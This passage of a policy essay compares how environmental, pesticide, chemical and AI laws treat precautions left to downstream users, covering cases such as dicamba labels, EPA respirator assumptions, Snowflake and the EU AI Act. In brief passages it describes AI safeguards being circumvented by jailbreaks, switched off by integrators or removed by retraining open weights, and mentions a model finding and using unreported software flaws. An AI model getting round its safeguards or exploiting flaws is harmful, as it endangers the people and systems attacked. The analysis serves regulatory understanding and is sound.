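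The narrower reason is easier to defend, because an agency has little use for information it can't act on. Commentators disagree about how far the majority's reasoning extends. Dobkin's *NEPA Narrowed* (2025) reads the decision as limiting the required reviews to impacts within an agency's regulatory authority. The National Law Journal's *Supreme Court's Seven County Decision Smooths the Way for Major Projects* argues that the Board's lack of authority wasn't essential to the result, which would let agencies leave out even more impacts. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven Counties Opinion* (2025) blames the Court's sloppy drafting for the confusion. American Legal Blogger (2025) reports that a federal appeals court has already relied on the decision to let the energy regulator approve a gas pipeline's border crossing without studying the upstream effects of the connecting pipeline.

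The Court did not overrule *Methow Valley*, but an agency's duty to discuss other people's precautions now has less support. Stevens had based that duty partly on NEPA itself and "more expressly" on federal regulations that the government has since rescinded. If the Forest Service treated the valley's new houses as separate projects today, a court might well let it leave them out of its environmental review. The county would then lose the advance notice that Stevens valued.

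The UK Supreme Court had reached the opposite result a year earlier, in *Finch v Surrey County Council*. In September 2019, the council permitted 20 years of oil production at Horse Hill without assessing the greenhouse gases from burning the oil (Norton Rose Fulbright, *Supreme Court judgment will significantly impact planning decisions for fossil fuel projects*). Kher (2024) reports that the court found the permission unlawful by three votes to two, because those emissions would inevitably follow. The majority contrasted oil with steel, which goes into so many products that any estimate of the later emissions would be guesswork. Courts have since followed *Finch* in quashing permission for a coal mine in Cumbria and consents for two North Sea fields.

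The two rulings differ because the legal rules differ, even though the oil from Utah is as sure to be burned as the oil from Surrey. Cornerstone Barristers' *Finch vs Surrey County Council* (2024) notes that the British case depended on the meaning of the 2017 regulations on environmental impact assessment, while the American majority relied heavily on deference to the agency. Neither court said that an agency must refuse a project because of its downstream effects, so Surrey could have assessed the emissions and approved the wells again.

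A general-purpose AI model is more like steel than oil, since nobody can list everything people will do with it. But a developer can predict some downstream effects once it has tested for them. After OpenAI saw Astra find and use two unreported software flaws, it could not reasonably have left hacking out of its review on the grounds that other people would do the hacking.

### A label that farmers could hardly follow

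Under the US Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) weighs a pesticide's costs against its benefits and can't register one that would have unreasonable adverse effects. The EPA includes the label's precautions in that calculation, so it matters whether farmers can follow them.

Dicamba is a weedkiller that also damages ordinary soybeans, fruit trees and vegetables. Monsanto developed soybeans and cotton that tolerate it, so that farmers could spray it over growing crops. But dicamba drifts as droplets, and it can evaporate after spraying and move again. When the EPA first approved this use in 2016, it expected the label's restrictions to keep dicamba out of neighbouring fields. In 2017, the first season, dicamba damaged more than 3.6 million acres of soybeans that couldn't tolerate it. Complaints of herbicide drift in 16 states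 rose above 3,000, up from an average of just under 1,000 a year between 2013 and 2015.

EPA responded with more restrictions. By October 2018, when it renewed the approval for two years, the label was 40 pages long. Farmers could spray only between one hour after sunrise and two hours before sunset, and only in a wind of three to ten miles per hour that wasn't blowing towards sensitive crops. They also couldn't spray when rain was coming or during a temperature inversion, in which a layer of warm air traps spray near the ground.

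Two specialists at Purdue University calculated how much time an earlier, less strict version of the label left for spraying. At one site in Indiana, they counted 47 legal hours in June 2018, with at least eight on only two days. Their count was generous because it excluded hours when it rained but not hours when the forecast alone would have ruled out spraying. A grain farmer in Kentucky described a field where compliance was impossible. The label forbade spraying when the wind blew towards sensitive crops, which surrounded the field, and it also forbade spraying in still air.

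However, in a 2018 survey by an Illinois trade association, about 66% of the commercial sprayers who responded said their operators could follow the label effectively, 28% said they could most of the time, and 6% said they couldn't. The respondents were reporting on their own compliance with the law, so the survey probably overstates it.

In *National Family Farm Coalition v. EPA* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western states, struck down the 2018 approval of dicamba. It found that EPA had failed to acknowledge the risk that many farmers wouldn't comply with the label. In *CBD v. EPA* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona likewise found that EPA had assumed farmers would follow the dicamba label, although the evidence showed that its instructions were "difficult if not impossible" to follow.

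This was only one of several errors. EPA had also underestimated how many acres farmers had planted with the tolerant soybeans, refused to estimate the damage, and ignored both the quarrels between neighbours and the pressure on farmers to buy tolerant seed in self-defence. It's therefore uncertain whether the impractical label alone would have defeated the approval. The pressure to buy seed is still relevant, because a farmer who never used dicamba couldn't make the neighbours follow the label, and often the only precaution left was to buy the same tolerant seed that had created the problem.

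The dicamba ruling is compatible with *Methow Valley*. The Forest Service could approve the resort whether or not the county acted, because NEPA didn't make approval depend on how much harm remained. EPA's approval of dicamba did depend on the remaining harm, and the agency had evidence that the people it was relying on often couldn't take the precautions it expected.

### EPA's later decisions on dicamba

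EPA approved dicamba again later in 2020, and on 6 February 2024 the district court in Arizona vacated that approval too. This time the court found that EPA had broken the rules on public input, according to a Reuters analysis republished as Inside Retail's *How has the US changed course on pesticides?* Farmers couldn't spray dicamba over their crops in 2025.

Exactly two years after that ruling, EPA approved Bayer's Stryax, BASF's Engenia and Syngenta's Tavium for the 2026 and 2027 seasons. The labels expire on 6 February 2028, according to K-State Agronomy eUpdate's *EPA Approves Dicamba Over-the-Top Applications Through 2027*.

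EPA's *Registration of Dicamba for Use on Dicamba-Tolerant Crops* keeps the 2018 limits on wind speed and time of day for spraying. It increases the downwind buffer from 110 to 240 feet, although farmers can reduce it by using other protections such as hooded sprayers. The forecast must now be dry for 48 hours instead of 24. Farmers must also add twice as much of an agent that reduces evaporation, and they can't spray on days when the temperature will reach 95°F.

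These measures should reduce drift when farmers follow them, but several also leave fewer hours for spraying. EPA found no unreasonable risk "when applied according to label directions". That finding assumes farmers will follow the label, which is much the same assumption that failed in 2020. The agency's answer is to enforce the label, which it describes as law, with fines for violations and possible prosecution for deliberate ones. It also requires yearly training and a record of every application. But in 2018 the Kentucky farmer had told EPA that violators there regarded fines as a cost of doing business.

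FIFRA's ordinary test for registration also refers to a pesticide's effects when it is used "in accordance with widespread and commonly recognized practice". On that wording, farmers' common practices should matter as well as the label's instructions. Conditional registration has a different test. Accounts differ on which kind of registration EPA granted dicamba. DTN's *EPA Green Lights OTT Dicamba Again* (2026) calls the new registration conditional, while the National Family Farm Coalition's *Petition for Review* (2026) calls it unconditional. The National Agricultural Law Center reports that EPA had proposed an unconditional one.

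One clear improvement over the 2018 decision is that EPA plans to monitor compliance and damage for two seasons, and then continue, tighten or revoke the approval. Reports will be a poor measure of damage unless EPA corrects for underreporting. An Indiana official estimated in 2017 that only one in ten affected farmers filed a formal complaint.

The coalition and other groups asked the Ninth Circuit on 20 February 2026 to set the approval aside. They say the approval is in many ways more permissive than earlier ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Environmental Groups Sue EPA for Greenlighting Dicamba Herbicide* (2026). The court doesn't seem to have ruled yet.

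In September one of these groups published records of how EPA had chosen the restrictions. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Documents* (2026), in May 2025 EPA offered Bayer two options for hot weather. One would have banned spraying above 85°F. The other, which Bayer chose, allowed it between 85°F and 95°F on a smaller area. The final version lets farmers treat half of their unsprayed acres in such weather and makes them wait two days before treating the rest. It is reasonable to consult the maker about what is practical, but the option Bayer chose is more complicated for farmers to follow and harder for inspectors to check. The group, which is a party to the case, also quotes a campaigner's claim that drift in 2026 was as bad as ever or worse, but it gives no count to support this.

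### Do workers wear the respirator?

EPA has had a similar dispute about factory workers. Under another law, the Toxic Substances Control Act, the agency evaluates chemicals already on the market and must regulate any that it finds present an unreasonable risk. In its first evaluations after Congress strengthened the law in 2016, EPA often assumed that workers had suitable gloves and respirators and wore them properly.

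EPA announced in June 2021 that it would stop making this assumption. It pointed out that workplace-safety law doesn't cover some workers, such as the self-employed, and that some employers break the law. In May 2024 it made the policy a binding rule. When EPA decides whether a risk is unreasonable, it can't treat exposure as lower by assuming that workers wear protective equipment. In September 2025 it proposed to reverse this part of the rule and consider protective equipment and other workplace controls where information about them is reasonably available. The 2024 rule applies until a final rule replaces it.

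Assuming that people will use protective equipment can change the result of a risk assessment. In 2020 the EPA found unreasonable risks in 47 of the 53 uses of methylene chloride, a solvent found in paint strippers. When it revised the finding in 2022 without that assumption, the number rose to 52.

Chemical companies argue that many employers already provide this equipment and that the law often requires them to. They say that if EPA ignores the equipment, it evaluates working conditions that may not exist and can impose unnecessary rules. The objection is fair when EPA has good evidence of what workers wear. A sealed plant with trained staff and regular air tests is very different from a garage where someone strips furniture.

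The main argument against assuming that others will take precautions is that the assumption can remove the duty to require them. If EPA assumes that everyone wears a respirator, it may find no unreasonable risk, and then it has no duty to require the respirators its finding depends on. Under the 2024 rule, EPA first assesses the risk without assuming that workers use protective equipment. It can then require the equipment as part of the remedy, in a rule that is enforceable against employers who ignore it.

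Evidence about actual use would help both sides, because a respirator's benefit falls quickly when people take it off. As a hypothetical example, suppose a respirator removes 90% of a vapour and a worker wears it for 90% of the time they are exposed. The worker still inhales 19% of what an unprotected worker would, with 10% coming from the time the respirator is off and 9% (a tenth of the remaining 90%) from the time it is on. If the worker wears it only half the time, the figure is 55%.

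The professional painter in ECHA's example, who was only just within the safe level with a respirator on, has even less room for error. If exposure builds up evenly over an eight-hour day, the painter would exceed the safe level after taking the respirator off for less than a minute. That level includes a safety margin, so the painter probably wouldn't fall ill, but the assessment would no longer hold.

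### What people do with precautions left to them

Three cases from medicine, chemicals and software give some idea of how often downstream precautions fail, and why.

The first concerns fast-acting fentanyl products, such as lozenges and sprays that patients absorb through the lining of the mouth or nose. They relieve sudden cancer pain, but they can kill someone whose body isn't already used to strong opioids. From 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had manufacturers run a programme to restrict these products. Doctors who prescribed them for outpatients had to enrol, study the risks and pass a test, and pharmacies had to enrol too. Doctors and patients also signed an agreement about safe use.

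Rollman and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2019) used nearly 5,000 pages of FDA records, obtained through a freedom-of-information request, to review the programme's results up to 2017. Most of the doctors and pharmacists in the manufacturers' surveys knew the main rules. But insurance claims and similar data suggested that about 35% to 55% of patients who received these drugs weren't tolerant to opioids. Such data can miss opioids that patients paid for in cash, so the true share may have been lower. The study also can't show how many unsuitable patients would have received the drugs without the programme. Even so, a large share of the prescriptions appear to have been unsafe, although nearly everyone involved had enrolled and passed the test.

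In December 2020 the FDA changed the programme so that doctors had to document a patient's tolerance with each outpatient prescription. This was a better safeguard because the check took place when the doctor decided to prescribe. The earlier test showed that doctors had learned the rule, but not whether they followed it with later patients.

Chemical suppliers sometimes fail at an earlier stage, by sending incorrect instructions. In 2023, inspectors in 28 European countries checked more than 2,500 of the safety data sheets that REACH requires, and about 35% didn't comply. Some of the errors were probably minor, and inspectors don't pick companies at random. But more protection can be lost at each later step. If 65% of workshops receive a correct sheet and, hypothetically, 80% of those follow it, only 52% have the protection that the supplier's assessment assumed.

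In the third case, from 2024, criminals stole data from customers of Snowflake, which stores and analyses other businesses' data in the cloud. Mandiant, a security firm that investigated the thefts, found that the criminals had logged in with passwords that malware had stolen, in some cases years earlier. The accounts they entered didn't use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. Snowflake offered this protection but left it to customers to turn it on. Mandiant and Snowflake notified about 165 organisations that might be affected, and found no evidence that the criminals had broken into Snowflake's own systems.

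Snowflake had done its part if customers are responsible for their own accounts, but many of the people harmed weren't its customers. The thieves took records of calls and texts covering nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers, most of whom had probably never heard of Snowflake and couldn't have turned on the second login check themselves. In July 2024 Snowflake let administrators make the check compulsory, and from that October it required the check by default for password sign-ins to new accounts. It could have made these changes earlier, though they would have caused customers some inconvenience.

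The failures had different causes. Many doctors seem to have known the fentanyl rule but not applied it, some chemical users received the wrong instructions, and some of Snowflake's customers never switched on a protection they already had. More training would do little for the chemical users or Snowflake's customers. Some farmers using dicamba understood the label but still couldn't find an hour when spraying was legal.

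### How much misuse goes through those who take the precaution?

The Snowflake thefts also show why the share of customers with a safeguard can be misleading. The criminals needed accounts without the second check, so the number of other customers who had it made little difference to them.

The earlier example of safety filters for open models, in which 60% of integrators installed a filter that stopped 90% of misuse, used the same kind of figure. Its 54% reduction is correct only if 60% of misuse passes through those integrators. The reduction equals the filter's success rate multiplied by the share of misuse that passes through the integrators who install it. If four-fifths of misuse goes through the other integrators, the reduction is only 90% of the remaining 20%, or 18%.

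All the numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Situation | Misuse that meets the filter | Success rate | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% install it, and misuse is spread evenly | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| 60% install it, and four-fifths of misuse goes elsewhere | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| The same, with a nearly perfect filter | 20% | 99% | 19.8% |
| The same as the second row, after integrators responsible for half of the unfiltered misuse install it | 60% | 90% | 54% |
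| Every integrator has it | 100% | 90% | 90% |

In the second situation, a developer that spends a year improving the filter from 90% to 99% prevents less than two more percentage points of misuse. It would prevent far more by finding the integrators that attract the most misuse and getting them to install the existing filter.

Someone who wants a model's help with a crime also has good reason to try several products, including ones without the filter. If half of the people whom the filter stops succeed through a product without it, the 18% reduction falls to 9%. An average compliance rate is therefore more misleading for deliberate misuse than for dicamba, because farmers who misjudge the wind aren't looking for a way around the label.

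An approval body that relies on integrators' filters needs to know where the misuse happens. A developer with an API could sample confirmed abuse cases and record how many came through products with the filter switched on, though this would miss undetected abuse. If only 20 of 100 cases did, the filter might be working, or most abusers might never have tried the products that use it. To find out which, the developer would also need the integrators' records of how many attempts the filter blocked.

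## What do AI laws and liability rules require of the developer?

In the EU, the developer of a frontier AI model decides whether to release it and doesn't need a public agency's approval. An American pesticide maker, by contrast, needs the EPA's approval before farmers can spray its product. EU law still gives the AI developer duties to carry out before release, and authorities can fine it for neglecting them. If someone is hurt, liability law determines who pays.

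Under the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, a company that develops an AI product and puts it on the market is a "provider", and a business that uses the product in its work is a "deployer". The Act also distinguishes a model from a system, which is a finished product such as a chatbot. In the hospital example, the developer is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the ward assistant built on it, and the hospital is the deployer.

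### Reducing the risk of a high-risk system

The Act treats some systems as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or deciding who gets credit, and others because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety check. An assistant that suggests drug doses would probably fall into the second group.

*Article 9* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, to a level "judged to be acceptable". The provider must first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. This is much the same order that a machine manufacturer must follow.

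The provider must consider how much deployers are likely to know and where they will probably use the system, so the software firm can't assume that a tired nurse will spot every wrong dose. Before selling the assistant, the firm must also test it against measures and thresholds that it chose before testing began.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. This prevents regulators from blaming a software firm for an understaffed ward. But it also lets the firm leave the risk from understaffing out of the total risk it has to judge acceptable, even though patients still face it.

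The Act doesn't define "acceptable". *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, an article in the London School of Economics' research archive, links the term to the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that principle, a company keeps reducing a risk until the next step would cost far more than it is worth. Suppose a second automatic check would prevent one serious overdose every two years. The software firm should probably add the check if it costs €50,000 a year, but could probably leave it out at €50 million. The phrase "technically feasible", read literally, would require the check at either price.

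None of this binds the software firm yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Commission had wanted to link the start to the availability of technical standards, but legislators preferred fixed dates, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE. The amendment also removed machinery from the Act's main high-risk rules. For example, the maker of a press that uses AI to detect the operator's hand will instead follow matching requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation.

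### When a downstream company becomes the provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system it didn't build if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. The same applies if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. For example, a recruitment agency that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the chatbot's maker no longer has the provider's responsibilities for that system.

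The maker must still help the new provider. The 2026 amendment specifies that the maker must supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose "known limitations and failure modes", and give the new provider targeted access for testing. This gives the new provider some of what it needs to carry out its responsibility. The amendment also makes a breach of these duties punishable by a fine.

However, the maker owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system", and a single sentence in the chatbot's terms might be enough to do that. The agency would then have the same duties but no right to the documentation, the list of known failures or the test access.

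A reasonable argument for the exception is that a company that has refused to support a use shouldn't have to do engineering work for customers who ignore the refusal, and that the agency can choose a chatbot whose maker supports hiring. But if the agency goes ahead anyway, applicants are worse off because the agency knows less about how the chatbot fails. A machine manufacturer, by contrast, has to design for predictable misuse even if the manual forbids it. As Article 25 is worded, the chatbot's maker could see from its logs that hundreds of agencies use it to rank applicants and still refuse to help them.

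The word "clearly" may limit the exception. OpenAI's service terms state that its services aren't intended for diagnosis or treatment, but its usage policies allow high-stakes medical actions with human review. A software firm could argue that OpenAI hasn't clearly excluded medical systems.

Under a separate paragraph of Article 25, a company that supplies a model or tool for someone else's high-risk system and the provider of that system must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. That paragraph doesn't repeat the exception for excluded uses, so a developer that sells API access to the maker of a ward assistant seems to need such an agreement whatever its general terms say, though it can still decline the customer.

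Publishers of free and open-source tools don't need an agreement, but publishers of general-purpose models do. It's hard to see how this would work for a model that anyone can download, since the developer may never learn who has built a medical product on it. According to CERRE, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, was preparing guidelines on these duties in June 2026. It may also publish voluntary contract terms.

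### What the developer must tell integrators

Providers' duties for the models themselves took effect earlier, in August 2025. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a model's provider to give integrators information that enables "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The provider must keep this information up to date and, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, offer it without waiting for a request.

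The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its architecture and size, the formats it accepts, the tools needed to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. The annex has no entry for known hazards, test results or residual risks. The developer must document its evaluation results, but in a separate file that it gives to the AI Office and national authorities on request.

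A developer could complete every line of Annex XII of the EU AI Act without mentioning that its model gives a dangerous dose once in 200 answers. Leaving out that error rate would probably still breach Article 53, which requires the developer to give integrators a good understanding of the model's limitations. But an official would find it harder to notice the omission than to spot a blank line in a form. REACH, the EU chemicals regulation, gives users more practical help because a supplier's exposure scenario sets out the conditions under which a use is safe.

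An integrator that gets too little information from the developer can complain to the European Commission through its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened on 31 July. The complaint must give reasons and, where possible, evidence. It can't be anonymous, which may discourage a small firm whose product depends on the developer's goodwill. A patient, or a water company that fears an attack, can't use the channel because neither has built a system on the model.

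Developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide this documentation unless the model is powerful enough to present what the Act calls systemic risk. The Commission applies the exemption only if the licence allows access, use, modification and distribution without monetisation, and the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use.

### Customers who modify the model

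The AI Act does not address who has to comply after a customer modifies a general-purpose model, according to law firm Orrick's note *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The Commission filled the gap with guidelines in July 2025. Under these guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third as much computing as training the original model did.

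Modifiers often won't know how much compute went into training the original model. If they can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. A modifier that exceeds the threshold usually has to document only its own changes and data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

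Few modifiers will come close to the threshold. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker with at least $1 million to spend on retraining gpt-oss. At a rough price of $2 an hour for a processor that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $1 million buys 500,000 hours, or about 7 × 10²³ operations. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so $1 million would buy only about a fifth of the operations needed to reach it.

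The Commission deliberately set a high threshold so that ordinary businesses can adapt models without the paperwork required of a frontier developer. Computing is also easy to measure, but it is a poor indicator of danger because removing a model's refusals takes far less of it than teaching the model a new skill. Williams and colleagues wanted targeted duties for downstream developers who can raise the risk to an unacceptable level, but few of them will reach this threshold. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

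A developer can also avoid being the model's provider by explicitly excluding distribution in the EU, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Otherwise, if a downstream company puts a product containing the model on sale there, the developer normally keeps the duties for the model and the downstream company has those for the system.

### Risks that stay with the model's developer

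The strongest duties for frontier developers are in Article 55, which covers models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk, and the Commission can add other models. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, but must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold.

Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by testing it as an attacker would. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. It must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

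The word "use" means a developer can't leave hacking out of its assessment on the grounds that customers would do it. The Act's definition of systemic risk, quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, also covers reasonably foreseeable harm "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". Open-weight models aren't exempt from these rules, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break them.

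Article 55 doesn't define adequate mitigation. The main guidance is the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter sets out what a developer does before a release.

Under Measure 4.1, the developer first defines measurable levels for each systemic risk, based on what the model can do. It explains which levels it would accept and why, then applies these criteria with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, for tests that understated its abilities, and for mitigations being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted".

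Each of those three words describes something that can happen downstream. A user circumvents a filter with a jailbreak, an integrator deactivates one because it is slow, and an attacker subverts refusal training by training the model further. A developer that knows integrators sometimes switch off a filter therefore can't count the filter's full effect. This is stricter than the EPA's assumption that farmers follow the dicamba label.

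Under Measure 4.2, the developer may proceed only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. If it doesn't, it has to restrict, delay, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add mitigations, and assess the risks again. The developer loses some of these options once the weights are public, so an open-weight release has to rely more on its safety margin.

Measure 5.1 similarly requires mitigations to be appropriate, including robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks and further training, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". Refusal training might meet this requirement for a model offered through an API, where account checks back it up, but might fail it for a model that people can download and retrain, because the account checks no longer apply.

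The developer also has to report its reasoning to the AI Office, including the limitations of each mitigation and any uncertainties and assumptions about how others will use the model and build it into their systems. For example, a company that assumes most integrators will install its filter has to report that assumption, but the code doesn't require it to tell the integrators.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI haven't signed, so the code doesn't cover the developers of many leading open-weight models. If these companies put their models on the EU market, they still have to comply with the AI Act and must show the Commission that they do so by other adequate means.

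Signing the code doesn't guarantee that a developer complies with the law. The code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, and legislators added in the 2026 amendment that such codes have "limited legal effect". The Commission could still find a signatory's mitigations inadequate.

### Does a tool count if nobody has to use it?

Measure 5.1 lists eight examples of safety mitigations, including "offering tools for other actors to use" against the model's systemic risks. A developer that publishes a free filter alongside its weights could argue that the filter is a type of mitigation expressly listed in the code.

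It would be right about that, but the example doesn't settle whether the mitigation is sufficient. Measure 5.1 calls for mitigations that are appropriate and make the risk acceptable, and Measure 4.1 calls for the developer to allow for the possibility that they will be deactivated. An integrator that never installs the filter has the same protection as one that turns it off.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would contribute to ten serious incidents a year without a filter, and that the developer accepts at most two. The filter stops 90% of the misuse that reaches it. To cut incidents by the required 80%, about 89% of all misuse would have to pass through products with the filter. If only 60% does, 4.6 incidents a year remain, which exceeds the developer's own limit.

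On this reading, the example in the code still has some value for open-weight models. Their developers usually can't force anyone to install anything, but some tools appeal to the people who would install them. A hospital has good reason to run software that catches wrong doses, and a network owner has good reason to run a program that finds security holes before an attacker does. Such tools can reduce harm considerably without any obligation to use them. Voluntary tools do much less when the person who would have to install them is the person they are meant to stop.

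A developer that offers its model through an API can also require customers to use the filter and check that they keep it on. Microsoft or another cloud host could do the same for open-weight models that it serves. The code doesn't require either step, but a developer that skipped either one would have to explain why the remaining risk was still acceptable.

A voluntary tool can meet part of what Measure 5.1 requires, but it could be enough alone only if the developer has evidence that the right people use it. Neither the Commission nor a court seems to have ruled on this.

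### A ban that includes predictable misuse

A newer rule leaves less to the developer's judgement. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans certain AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban obviously covers systems made for the purpose. According to the amending regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union, it also covers a general image generator if three things are true:

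- Such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result.
- Users can get them without significant technical modification of the system.
- The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The provider must account for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to bypass the safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. The user's guilt therefore doesn't excuse the provider, and both can face penalties for the same image.

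The legislators gave examples of suitable safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and restricting use. They recognised that a provider can do more about later misuse if it runs the system itself, and they allow for open-source release when judging whether a provider's corrections are reasonable. But a provider must still have adequate safeguards when it publishes the system.

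The words "significant technical modification" will probably cause disputes. The original provider of an open model may escape the ban if an expert needs weeks to retrain the model before it will produce the images, but probably won't if a ten-minute change in the settings is enough. Someone who publishes a version with the safeguards removed could count as the provider of a banned system.

This rule comes closer than Article 55 to stating what a developer must achieve against a known misuse. Legislators could write it that way because they had a specific harm in mind and could describe the bad output. Help with hacking is harder to judge from the output, since a security company may need the same code as a criminal.

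### What American state laws leave out

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to frontier developers but places most of its duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, apply mitigations, and review those mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model. A company that doesn't follow its framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

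SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, so it covers both APIs and open weights. A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment.

The law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. It also doesn't require the developer to check that customers can carry out any precautions it relies on, or to give integrators the kind of documentation that Article 53 requires. A framework could depend heavily on customers' filters and still comply, as long as the developer described its approach honestly and followed it.

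Under SB 53, harm that a model causes together with other software doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if the model didn't materially contribute to it. If a customer builds an agent that attacks a power station, the developer can't ignore the danger merely because the customer wrote the scaffolding. It would have to show that its model didn't materially contribute to the harm.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have attributed harm done by someone else to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could have prevented or reduced the harm by reasonable means.

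Under that test, a developer could have been held responsible for criminal misuse of its model if its own evaluations had made the misuse predictable and a better safeguard would have stopped it, but not for a crime it could not have predicted. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, dropped the ban on unreasonable risk and largely follows California's focus on published frameworks and incident reports.

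California's approach lets a state demand honesty from developers before it knows what a safe frontier model looks like. Researchers and customers can also compare the published frameworks. But this openness only helps people who can act on it. A large bank may read a framework and buy from a different developer, whereas the water company with 15-year-old control software isn't a customer, so it doesn't have that option.

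### Who pays under European product liability law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not negligent. It counts software as a product, including AI systems and software accessed over a network. This ends a long dispute about whether the 1985 directive covered software.

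Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's foreseeable use and any instructions and warnings. But according to the directive's recitals, a warning alone can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A developer therefore doesn't escape liability for a dangerous fault just by describing it in the system card.

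The directive also covers makers of defective components. If the ward assistant gives a patient the wrong dose, the patient can sue the software firm that made the assistant, and can also sue the model's developer if a defect in the model made the assistant defective. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the assistant's design or the firm's instructions. If both companies are liable, the patient can recover the whole amount from either.

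| What happened to the patient | Software firm | Model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| The model was sound, but the firm omitted a dose limit that the assistant needed | Liable | Not liable |
| A defect in the model made the assistant defective | Liable | Liable |
| A defective assistant gave a wrong dose, and a nurse carelessly missed it | Still liable in full to the patient | Liable in full only if the model was defective |
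| The firm built on a defective open-source model that was supplied outside any commercial activity | Liable | Exempt |
| A reseller substantially modified the assistant and introduced the defect | Not liable; the reseller is | Not liable |

The directive doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party contributed to the harm, so the nurse's mistake doesn't lower what the companies owe. The recitals give the example of an intruder who exploits a security flaw in a product. A developer therefore can't defeat a claim over a defective safeguard merely by pointing to the person who got around it. The injured person still has to show that the safeguard was defective, and a successful attack alone doesn't prove that, because no product stops every attack.

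No contract can exclude or limit this liability to the injured person. A clause making the customer responsible for safe use does not affect the patient's claim, although it may affect how the companies later share the cost of compensation.

The open-source exemption covers free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. It plainly protects a student who shares a model for free, but it's less clear whether courts will apply it to a large company that gives away weights to attract developers to its other products.

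When the exemption does apply, the law itself passes the risk downstream. A commercial firm that builds a free model into its product is liable for defects in the model, while the volunteer who wrote it is not. The firm therefore has good reason to test what it downloads, but it may not be able to find defects that the model's maker missed.

A developer's control after release also affects its liability. Normally a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. It loses that defence if the defect came from a software update, or a missing safety update, that was within its control. A developer that serves its model through an API can lose the defence this way, while one that has published the weights can argue that it no longer controls old copies. The directive could therefore give a cautious company a small reason to give up control,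 even though control lets it prevent harm. But a court might find that a model whose safeguards anyone can remove was already defective when the developer published it.

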